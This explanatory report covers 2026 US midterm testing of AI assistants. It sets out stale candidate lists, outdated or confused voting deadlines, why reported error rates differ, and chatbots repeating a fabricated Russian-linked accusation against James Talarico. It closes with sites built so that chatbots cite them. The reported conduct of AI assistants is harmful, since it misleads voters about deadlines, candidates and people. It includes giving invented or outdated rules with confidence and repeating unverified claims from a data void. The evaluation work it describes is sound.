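A list of candidates is harder to keep correct than a single fact because one change anywhere makes the whole list wrong. If changes arrive at random, at an average of λ per month, the chance that a list is still right after t months is:

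P(still right) = e^(−λt)

Lytle's entry and Robson's exit were two changes in two months, so λ was at least 1 change per month for the Arizona governor's race. At that rate, a list of candidates has a 79% chance of being right after one week, 37% after one month, and 5% after three months. A description of a voting rule that changes once in ten years has about a 98% chance of being right after three months. These figures are only a guide, because real changes cluster around filing deadlines, but they show why a search index that is good enough for voting rules can be out of date for candidates.

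For example, a copy of Ballotpedia's page on the governor's race saved in April 2026 still had its content from mid-January, with race ratings no later than 13 January. It listed Robson, who had left the race two months before the copy was saved, and omitted Lytle. It also gave the old primary date and filing deadline. All this was accurate when Ballotpedia's staff wrote it, and an assistant would have found nothing on the page to show that it had since become wrong.

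Ballotpedia's *Hugh Lytle* already described him as a candidate in a copy from 2 February, six days after he announced his campaign. An assistant searching Ballotpedia could therefore have found or missed his name, depending on which page it opened and how old the search tool's copy was.

A model's training data can make it more likely to open the wrong page. Ballotpedia's *Arizona gubernatorial election, 2026 (August 4 Republican primary)* lists Andy Biggs, David Schweikert and Robson. Ballotpedia's *Arizona gubernatorial election, 2026 (July 21 Republican primary)* lists Biggs, Schweikert and Scott Neely. A model whose training ended before February 2026 would have learned the August date. If it searched with that date, the older August page would be the closer match.

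Official sites also have outdated pages. *Getting Started*, a guide for candidates from Yuma County, Arizona, has appeared in search results with the old primary date and a filing period ending on 6 April. The Arizona Secretary of State's guide for candidates gives the correct 2026 filing periods, but the same page includes registration deadlines from 2020 and placeholder text about "empowered manufactured products". States United recommends that assistants rank official sites above others. This would help with questions about candidates only if the assistant also checked the date of each page.

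A list made before the primary also stops being useful once the primary is over. According to The Green Papers, the November ballot has four candidates for governor: Hobbs, Biggs, Risa Lombardo of the Green Party and Teri Hourihan of No Labels. Only Hobbs and Biggs were among the six candidates Ballotpedia listed in mid-January.

### Wikipedia links and missing names

ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor contained an average of 5.61 links to Wikipedia, and its answers about the other two offices averaged 6.4 to 6.8. By the reconstructed counts, these roughly 46 answers contained about two thirds of the 429 Wikipedia links in the whole round. In nearly every condition, no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

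The assistants did cite official sources on other subjects, and state and local government sites received the most links overall. Another 822 links went to nonprofits that States United considers trustworthy, 521 to news outlets and 264 to sources it classed as mixed or unreliable, including Reddit and YouTube.

States United also recorded whether the text of each answer mentioned the state's election website. ChatGPT's answers did so 39.4% of the time and Google's written summaries 55.6%. The rates were 88.2% and 100% for questions about the nearest polling place, which depends on the voter's address, and 33.6% and 50% for all other questions. The assistants could evidently refer voters to the right office, but they did so much less often when they had an answer of their own.

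Wikipedia's share of the links doesn't prove that it caused the omissions, because States United doesn't report whether the articles ChatGPT cited were missing the same names. Volunteers can update an article within minutes of a well-reported withdrawal, and an article about a race often includes minor candidates whom news stories ignore. Comparing each answer with a copy of its sources saved on the same day would show whether the names were missing from the sources or ChatGPT left them out.

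Some of the omissions probably happened when the assistants wrote their answers. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop that assistants would name the Republican and the Democrat but no third-party candidates, so voters thought only two people were running. In Arizona, Lombardo and two other Greens had filed statements of interest by June 2025, more than seven months before the second round, so a search index that was a week out of date would not explain their omission.

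In its press release, States United (2026) nevertheless attributes the incomplete lists to historical training data and "snapshots of data". That explanation fits Lytle, who entered the race the day before the researchers began collecting Google's summaries, but not candidates who had been running for months. States United doesn't publish the missing names, so readers can't tell how many omissions fall into each group.

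A preference for prominent candidates would be consistent with other research. Finn, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2026 midterms* that generative AI tends to skew its answers about American politics towards the national level. An assistant with this tendency could easily leave out a minor candidate for state office, even when its search had found the name.

### Would a live feed make the lists complete?

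States United calls the problem "a structural limitation, not a temporary one", because of index lag. But it also recommends connecting assistants directly to candidate filing systems, which it expects would substantially improve the answers. The limitation is therefore in how these products get their information, since a language model could repeat a current list if its developer supplied one.

Several organisations maintain data that a developer could use. State election offices hold the original filings, and Ballotpedia sells access to a database of elections and candidates that its staff update. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, supplies voting information through an API that covers federal, state and local elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenAI and Democracy Works Partnership* (2026) includes "ballot information", though that term could mean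 the measures and offices on a ballot as well as the candidates.

At least one assistant already uses such a source for candidates. VoteMate, a ballot assistant, announced in May 2026 that it would have direct API access to Ballotpedia's data on elections, officeholders and ballot measures, according to GlobeNewswire's *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (2026). Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an earlier AI voter guide, which a research team built on Ballotpedia's data and evaluated during the 2024 election. States United finished its test before VoteMate's announcement and included neither product.

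ChatGPT, which far more people use, now has a live source for voting logistics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, says that ChatGPT has data from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. That should help with many of the questions States United asked, but it is not a feed of candidate filings.

Building a feed for every state takes a lot of manual work. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* explains that each jurisdiction publishes voting information differently, so the organization's researchers check the data themselves and update it when it changes. Democracy Works has an interest in stressing the difficulty because it supplies the solution, but Arizona's records support the point. The state uses separate filing periods for different kinds of candidate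 and a separate document for write-ins.

In the Arizona race, a feed of nomination papers would have left out much of the field in January, because most candidates couldn't file them yet. A feed of statements of interest would have included people who never became candidates, and could have kept listing Robson after she left. The public learned of Lytle's announcement and Robson's exit through the news, so keeping an accurate list in those weeks required combining official filings with news reports, as Ballotpedia's staff do.

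Official filings became much more useful after 23 March. *Everyone who filed to run for Arizona's state, legislative and federal offices* (Small, 2026) listed 31 people who had filed for the seven statewide offices. The list was still provisional, because opponents had until 6 April to challenge candidates' petitions in court. It also covered only the party primaries, so it left out candidates without a party, who go straight to the November ballot.

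Lytle was one of the candidates whose place on the ballot depended on the courts. Riley and Priest (2026) report that he had survived the challenges by 17 April, but his party had changed its name from Arizona Independent Party back to No Labels. An assistant that listed the right candidates could still have given the wrong party for Lytle.

A feed would therefore work best from mid-April, when the courts had settled most disputes and the primary was still three months away. States United tested the assistants earlier, when the field was least settled, so its rates may overstate how often lists were incomplete by the time people voted. For the earlier months, an assistant could date its list, say that filing was still open and link to the state's filings. It would also need to include the minor candidates it had found, and no feed can guarantee that it would.

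## Registration and mail ballot deadlines in the 2026 midterms

In a June 2026 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, about one in eight of AI assistants' answers to ordinary questions about voting was outdated or wrong. States change their rules for registering and voting by mail much less often than candidates enter or leave a race, so questions about these rules should be easier for assistants to answer correctly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that ISD researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

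Fifteen of the 20 questions were ordinary, such as when to register or whether someone else may return a ballot. Current and former election officials helped make them realistic. The other five were leading questions that assumed something false or disputed, for example about hacked voting machines. In English, the models rejected 91% of those claims, so the problems were mainly in the 1,800 answers to ordinary questions.

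The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Muse Spark and V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers switched web search on and set the location to the relevant state. They queried five models through an API and typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot. They picked several of the states because the law there had recently changed or was before the courts, which made the test harder than if they had chosen states at random.

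### How ISD separated outdated answers from inaccurate ones

The researchers wrote a full answer to every question, using official sites and news of lawsuits and new laws. A language model compared each response with the reference answer and flagged possible problems, then seven analysts read and rated the responses. An answer was "outdated" if it presented an earlier election's dates or the old version of a recently changed law as current. It was "inaccurate" if it contradicted the reference answer in some other way, such as by inventing a deadline or treating a conditional outcome as automatic. It was "incomplete" if the main point was right but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble.

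Separating outdated answers from inaccurate ones is useful because they need different fixes. More recent sources should correct an old deadline, but they may not stop a model from inventing one. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart, though. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late, and the researchers counted this as inaccurate. But 4 November was Election Day in 2025, so the model may have carried over the previous year's date.

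In English, 16% of the answers were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate (the total is 29% because the separate figures are rounded). De la Fuente and colleagues count only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, as able to seriously mislead voters. That figure is probably too low, because by their own definition an incomplete answer could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Some incomplete answers left out the deadline when the voter had asked how to vote, while others only lacked a useful detail. The share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore between 12% and 29%.

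### Results by model

The table shows what share of answers to ordinary questions the analysts rated accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the published drops between the two languages.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
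| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Each figure is based on 150 answers, and the researchers asked each question only once. The order of the four models that scored between 61% and 66% in English could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the top two is too large for that. Muse Spark's result is also less comparable because its answers were collected differently.

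DeepSeek relied on old information most often, in 30 of its 150 English answers (20%). Across all six models, about 54 of 900 English answers (6%) were outdated, so DeepSeek produced more than half of them. The other five models averaged about 3%.

DeepSeek also gave dates from the 2024 election 15 times and described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers. Claude made these mistakes nine and three times, respectively. Van Adrichem and colleagues had found that smaller models tend to treat the end of their training data as the present, and something similar may have happened here. The same error could also spoil a search, since a model that treats 2025 as the current year may well search for that year's deadlines.

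De la Fuente and colleagues chose each model because it was its company's free default, and the most expensive one to run gave the best answers. GPT-5.5 cost 17.5 cents per answer and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. The study's data therefore don't support its conclusion that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance.

### Two rules that had changed

The six models each answered every question in both languages, giving 12 answers per question. They did especially badly on four questions, with seven to nine of the 12 answers to each outdated or inaccurate. The Arizona question was about a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match the one on file. The voter has only a few days to "cure" the ballot by confirming that the signature is genuine.

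Arizona's older law gave voters five business days after Election Day to fix a problem with the signature on a mail ballot in any election that included a federal office. A temporary law, HB 2785, changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini still gave the old deadline. Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday 3 November, so the correct deadline was Sunday 8 November and the old one would have been Tuesday 10 November. A voter who relied on the old deadline and fixed the signature on Monday 9 November would have been a day late, and the ballot would not have counted.

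The new deadline had applied since 2024, so it was probably not too recent to be in the models' training data. Old descriptions of the rule may have outnumbered new ones, as may have happened with Nevada's registration deadline in the tests of January 2024. A temporary law adds another difficulty, because the permanent statute can stay on the books and on the legislature's website while a different rule is in force. If Arizona doesn't extend the temporary law, the old deadline may return after 2026, and a model that has learned the five-calendar-day deadline will then give an outdated answer.

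The Minnesota question was about what a voter needs when applying for an absentee ballot. The state requires a witness, who had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary until a 2024 law allowed any US citizen aged 18 or over. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, and models often repeated the old requirement.

This mistake does a different kind of harm. Someone who finds a registered Minnesota voter to sign has done more than the law requires, and the ballot is valid. But a student at a college in another state might know no registered Minnesota voters nearby and give up, although an American roommate could have signed.

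A voter who follows an outdated answer exactly can lose their vote if the old rule was more generous than the new one, as in Arizona. If the old rule was stricter, as in Pennsylvania, the answer wastes people's time or discourages them. Each of the six models gave, in at least one language, the outdated answer that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the outer envelope was missing or wrong. A 2025 court ruling had ended that practice. A voter who dates the envelope anyway loses nothing, but one who has already mailed an undated ballot might wrongly believe that it won't count.

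Some errors had little to do with outdated information. An Ohio voter who missed the deadline for changing an address can still vote under certain conditions, but models often gave the wrong polling place or exaggerated what happens to a provisional ballot cast there. Officials set a provisional ballot aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. Models also repeatedly gave answers implying that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

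### How an answer can be stale after a search

All six models could search, and their answers to ordinary questions included 9,757 citations, 60% of them to government sites. The models still repeated rules that had changed one or two years earlier.

A model with search switched on may not use it, which partly explains the stale answers. Some answers had no citations, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably didn't search for these. Only a third of the uncited answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. Skipped searches can't explain all the stale answers, since many of them cited sources.

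A broad search can also miss important details. Mail ballots in Utah have a field for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three more general questions about voting by mail, nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A page on how to vote by mail may not cover every exception, and a model that has found such a page may not search again for each detail in its answer. It then leaves the detail out or supplies it from its training data.

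A third possibility is that the model searches for the right thing but gets the wrong page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* examined 1,497 wrong answers that six commercial chatbots gave to questions about the news. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it. In Kale's test, too, poor queries and poor sources caused far more failures than misreading. For a question about voting, the page with different facts could easily be last year's notice from the same county, or Arizona's permanent statute.

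Preferring official sites doesn't prevent out-of-date answers. The two models that did best were GPT-5.5 and Gemini, yet government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. The number of sources doesn't explain their success either, since Gemini cited about nine per answer and GPT-5.5 about three. Official sites keep old pages online, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for outdated PDF files and material left over from previous elections.

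Officials also delete pages. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Tech Policy Press (2026) that many of the broken links chatbots gave in his group's tests led to the Department of Justice and the federal cybersecurity agency, where the Trump administration had taken the pages down. An assistant that gives such a link must have used a stored copy or reproduced the address from its training data, since the page is no longer live.

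The researchers tried to distinguish faults in the sources from faults in the models by comparing how widely scores varied within each state. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of the answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart, which the researchers took as a sign that current information was hard for any model to find. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina, where ChatGPT had gotten the changed mail deadline wrong in 2024. In both states, the information was evidently available, and some models used it much better than others.

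The reasoning is sensible but not conclusive for Arizona, because models trained on similar text can have learned the same outdated information, which would also produce similar scores. On the signature question, Gemini avoided the old deadline, and so did at least three of the ten answers from the other five models, so the current rule can't have been very hard to find unless those answers came from memory.

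### Why answers in Spanish were worse

Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, but missing information accounts for more of the fall, about 64%. Spanish speakers often got the right basic answer without the deadline or exception they needed to act on it.

The simplest question, whether people can vote by mail in a given state, showed one of the largest differences between English and Spanish. The models gave a complete and accurate answer 77% of the time when asked in English and 42% of the time when asked in Spanish. In Spanish, Muse Spark answered completely for only one of the ten states, and DeepSeek for two.

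The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain why they were less complete. The models chose similar kinds of sources in both languages. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed that literal translation sometimes merged terms that election law keeps separate, such as a voting location and a county election office. If the models read much the same pages in both languages, much of the loss probably happens when they write the answer. But the uncited Spanish answers were especially poor, so some of the loss may come from skipped searches. The published results don't separate these two causes.

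A state's overall score did not predict the gap between its English and Spanish results. Pennsylvania had the highest accuracy in English, at 82%, but dropped to 57% in Spanish. Minnesota dropped from 77% to 50%. States with larger Spanish-speaking populations did not clearly have better results either.

The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on the leading questions, where the models rejected 91% of the claims in English and 89% in Spanish. Fact-checkers had written about many of these claims at length, and rejecting one takes a single well-documented point. Explaining how to vote by mail takes several smaller details, and a model can miss any of them. The Spanish answers to the leading questions still directed people to official sources less often, 69% of the time compared with 81% in English, and one in six cited no source, compared with about 3% in English.

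Spanish has a great deal of text online, so AI assistants may be less accurate in other languages. In the news test by Stanford HAI, the five strongest systems were wrong about 16% of the time in Hindi and 5–8% of the time in the other five regions. Election offices in the United States also serve voters who speak languages with far less text than Spanish or Hindi, and nobody has published a comparable test for those languages.

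GPT-5.5 scored only seven points lower in Spanish than in English, a much smaller gap than most models had. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that general improvements will close the gap, and want developers to test whether answers in other languages are as complete as those in English.

### Wrong deadlines in the last weeks of the campaign

By October, an incorrect deadline could affect voters within days. That month, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that researches democracy, found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could lead a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out the study for IFPG, and NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

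The researchers put voters' real questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Mode and AI Overviews. Results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers on voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The overall rate was 13.9%, so the other four averaged about 7% if each chatbot answered the same number of questions.

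One voter asked for the date of the 2026 election in Michigan's 4th congressional district and added "how do I vote?" at the end. Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have registered too late. NPR doesn't give the dates, so it's impossible to tell whether Claude repeated an earlier election's deadlines or confused two deadlines from the same election. The deadlines were only part of what the voter asked about, and models in the June test also did worse on details that were only part of a broader question.

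Gemini 3.6 Flash made a similar error about mail ballots in Pennsylvania. Forum AI, the company that had tested four chatbots in May, tested eight models in a second round in the autumn. According to the news agency AFP, Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail ballot, a week after the actual deadline. Forum AI pointed out that a voter who followed this advice would have received the ballot too late to use it.

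Gemini probably confused two deadlines rather than giving an out-of-date one. It seems to have given 3 November, the day by which completed mail ballots had to arrive in Pennsylvania, as the deadline for requesting one. Both dates usually appear on the same official page, so a search could have found the right page and the model could still have picked the wrong date. Grok's false claim about ballot deadlines in nine states may have come from a similar confusion. A more recent training cutoff wouldn't have prevented either error.

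Many people could have received answers like these. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. AFP reports that only 40% trusted the tools on when, where and how to vote. Some of those who didn't presumably checked the answers, but a voter who believes there is another week to request a ballot may not check until the deadline has passed.

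### Whether API testing explains Claude's errors

Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman objected to IFPG's results for Claude, telling NPR that the researchers had collected part of their data through an API, so some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that a separate internal study had found similar results for Claude through the API and on the website.

The objection is plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 had scored noticeably better on the website than through the API in Anthropic's own tests of political even-handedness. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, list several companies' election safeguards and note that Claude should show voters who ask how to vote a banner directing them to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. A bare API test wouldn't show this banner. The banner wouldn't correct a false deadline in Claude's answer, but it would give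 the voter a good place to check.

IFPG's comparison is the most direct answer to the objection, but it is hard to judge because NPR didn't report how many questions the comparison covered or how close the results were. An independent comparison would need only a few hundred questions, asked on the same day through both routes.

Other evidence weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. In the June test, the researchers reached Claude and GPT-5.5 through the same API service, and GPT-5.5 did far better, so using the API doesn't by itself make a model inaccurate. It could still reduce Claude's accuracy more if Claude depends more on instructions that only the website adds. Copilot did nearly as badly as Claude. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, didn't question the method and said it had since improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

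### Why error rates ran from zero to nearly 40%

Within ten months, researchers reported error rates for election answers from zero to almost 40%.

| Test | Time in 2026 | What the testers used | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, three states | Any wrong claim, with omissions counted separately | 0% |
| Forum AI, first round | Published in May | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers |
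| ISD, from de la Fuente and colleagues | June | Six models with search, ten states | Outdated or inaccurate, in English | 12%, or 29% with incomplete answers |
| IFPG, from NPR | October | Seven chatbots, partly through an API | Outdated or inaccurate, on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, second round, from AFP | Autumn | Eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% of election-related answers |

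An error rate can vary several-fold depending on what counts as an error. ISD's researchers could have reported 6%, 12% or 29% from the same 900 English answers, depending on whether they added outdated and incomplete answers to inaccurate ones. IFPG's rate across all subjects was 5.1% for clear factual errors and 10.9% with misleading claims included. States United's figure would have been far from zero if it had counted lists with missing candidates as errors.

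Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the first round, in which the company put 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, health and other subjects to each of the four chatbots. Forum AI counted a whole answer as wrong if it contained a single wrong date, number or attribution. As in the officials' test of January 2024, this standard counts against long answers, and the chatbots' answers may have contained many facts. An answer with 40 claims, each 99% likely to be right, has a 33% chance of containing an error, while a short answer about a registration deadline might contain only three or four claims.

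Many of these errors would also matter less to a voter than a wrong deadline. In one, Claude attributed two quotes about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, instead of Adelita Grijalva. In the autumn round, it described Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, as a former school superintendent, which was someone else's job. Neither mistake would make anyone miss a deadline. Forum AI's widely quoted figure of 90% is an even poorer measure of how often deadlines are wrong, because it also includes biased answers and citations of state-controlled foreign media.

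Forum AI used AI models to grade the chatbots' answers, after adjusting the models until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The models could still have marked correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct. But they can't have wrongly flagged as many as 14% of correct answers from every chatbot, because ChatGPT's overall error rate was only about 9%. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, argued that without outside evaluation, AI companies are "grading their own homework". That is a fair point, though her company is in the business of providing such evaluation.

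Much less is known about the second round. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP did not give the number of questions or the scoring method, and named only some of the eight models. Forum AI found that chatbots did worse on voting logistics than on candidates, so their error rate on logistics was probably around 40% or higher. IFPG's rate for logistics at about the same time was 13.9%. Nobody can explain this large difference without the questions and the scoring rules.

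The choice of models explains another part of the range. States United tested ChatGPT and Google, whose models also did best in the June test. If ISD had tested only those two companies, about 13% of its English answers would have fallen short instead of 29%. In Forum AI's first round, across all subjects, 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Adding or dropping one chatbot can therefore shift an average by several points, and the rise from 36% to almost 40% between Forum AI's rounds doesn't show that chatbots got worse. Some headlines give only the worst result. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates "as high as 48 percent" in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides.

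Results also varied by state. In ISD's test, 7% of the answers for Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% for Ohio. This variation can't explain States United's result, because its three states (Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania) were all among ISD's ten. The difference in questions probably explains more. States United asked how to register and when the primary was, which official sites answer on their main pages. ISD also asked what happens when a signature doesn't match, or when a voter has moved and missed a deadline.

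Finally, an answer can become wrong without any change to the model. In January, 4 August was the correct date for Arizona's primary. Muse Spark still gave that date in June, four months after the state moved the primary to 21 July, and a voter who believed it would have arrived two weeks late. The same answer would have been correct at the start of States United's test but wrong in ISD's.

IFPG's 5.9% is the closest of these figures to the risk of a harmful mistake for someone asking in October 2026 how to vote, because it counts only errors that could mislead a voter about what to do. It is an average over seven chatbots that differed widely, and ISD's results suggest that the risk was higher in states that had recently changed their rules.

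## A fabricated accusation in the 2026 Texas Senate race

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him as a schoolboy. The accusation was false. The account used the name of one of Talarico's former pupils, who said in an interview for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) that he wasn't the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him.

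The next morning, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked about it. The accusation was less than a day old and had never been true, unlike the outdated information behind many of the wrong answers about voting deadlines.

### From the videos to the correction

X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, which shows that the videos were posted at 10:10 am Texas time. The two early-afternoon times come from saved copies of web pages that Lead Stories links to. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence, describes NewsGuard's test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns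 New Credibility*.

| Time in Texas | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 10:10 am | A month-old account with few followers posts the videos, and 15 accounts that a researcher identified as bots share the post immediately |
| About 10 pm | Three X accounts with large followings post one of the videos |
| 21 October, morning | AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeat the accusation to NewsGuard |
| About 1 pm | Lead Stories searches Google News and Yahoo News and finds no report of the claim from an established outlet |
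| By 1:45 pm | NewsGuard has published an article debunking the videos |
| Later that day | Lead Stories publishes its interview with the former pupil |
| Late evening | X has suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two have deleted their posts |

NewsGuard published its article no more than about 27½ hours after the videos appeared. One of the videos received roughly 857,000 views in its first 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. The assistants gave their false answers towards the end of that first day.

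Researchers at Alethea, Clemson University and the analysis company Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports that the same group invented a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) describes another fake from late October, which used a former intern's name to attack Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies such fakes, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video.

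AFP repeated NewsGuard's test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and this time the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google told AFP that its systems had "quickly updated to surface the latest reporting". Microsoft described "a rapidly developing situation with limited reliable information available" and said that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated.

Microsoft accurately described a shortage of reliable information, but that shortage was a reason not to repeat the accusation. Google's correction depended on journalists and fact-checkers publishing something its systems could find. Neither correction could help a Texan who asked on the morning of 21 October and then voted early. Copilot and Gemini had declined many election questions in 2024, and declining here would have done less harm than the answers they gave.

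AFP doesn't report how many assistants NewsGuard asked about Talarico, so the three failures can't be turned into an error rate.

### Why the assistants could not check the claim

On the morning of 21 October, posts repeating the accusation were spreading on X and no established news outlet had examined it, which created a data void. A search using the words of the question would therefore have returned either the false claim or nothing relevant.

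The sources of the false answers are not entirely clear. Brandt notes that the pages AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. A voter who opened them would have found nothing to support the answer. The summary may have drawn on a post it didn't cite, or it may have taken the claim from the question, since NewsGuard had asked whether someone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse.

A "yes" to that question could be defended as literally correct, because an account on X had made the accusation. But a voter would take it to mean that a former pupil had come forward. A useful answer would have said that the claim came from a new account with few followers and that no news organisation had confirmed it. X had also flagged that the account might be hiding its location.

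The models' training data was no help either, because the videos, like Biden's withdrawal in 2024, came after training had ended. Older information may even have made the claim more believable. Talarico did teach at the San Antonio school named in the post, from 2011 to 2013, and the Texas Tribune had written about his teaching in January. An assistant that checked those details would have found them correct, but they were no evidence for the accusation, because anyone inventing a story about a candidate can look up where he used to work.

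AI Overviews had repeated early rumours before. *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* (Bansal, 2025) describes how the summaries misidentified someone as a possible suspect after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, a right-wing commentator, in September 2025. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, told Bansal that AI systems take in speculation from social media, lose its context and return it as "authoritative answers". The Talarico videos were a deliberate deception, whereas such rumours often start with honest confusion, and Grok's false ballot deadlines in 2024 seem to have started with Grok itself.

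Brandt considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to fool chatbots or merely benefited from them. The known steps in the campaign, including the replies to politicians and journalists, look like an ordinary attempt to reach people on X.

### Old myths and new falsehoods

Assistants are much better at rejecting false claims that have circulated for years, as ISD found in June when it asked leading questions. In a 2026 Brennan Center study, major chatbots also rejected common conspiracy theories, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged, even when researchers challenged them repeatedly. According to AFP, the center described the chatbots as "sympathetic listeners to skeptical users" that still refused to endorse the theories.

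MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), citing the study's appendix, reports that 32.5% of the answers had at least one factual error and 34.7% had some problem with citations. Some answers may have had both problems, so the share with at least one is between 34.7% and 67.2%.

These figures are compatible with the good results on conspiracy theories. Courts, election officials and journalists have rejected the rigged-machine claim so often that a model can get the conclusion right from memory. The same answer might still give a voter a false detail about how officials test the machines.

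The Brennan Center also found that most of the systems it tested were poor at recognising AI-generated election images. A voter who showed an assistant a still from the Talarico videos might therefore not have learned that they were fake. Lead Stories used a specialised detection tool, which rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. But Lead Stories' interview with the former pupil, which no assistant could have conducted, is much stronger evidence.

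Assistants can reject recent false claims as well as old ones. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Every chatbot corrected the false premise, and so did AI Overview.

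The shelling almost certainly happened after the models' training cutoffs, so they must have learned about it through search. Reliable reports were available by the August test, but on 21 October the assistants were asked about a claim that nobody had yet investigated. Whether a reliable page exists seems to matter more than whether the claim is older than the model's training data.

### Websites written for chatbots to cite

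Campaigns can also fill a data void with mostly true material through generative engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging web content so that AI assistants find and repeat it. The practice grew out of search engine optimisation, which is meant to move a page up in search results. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

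NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examines a network of 37 sites that the security company VisionHeight identified. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive US House race. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, had published only 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, the Democrat in Michigan's 4th congressional district. Someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

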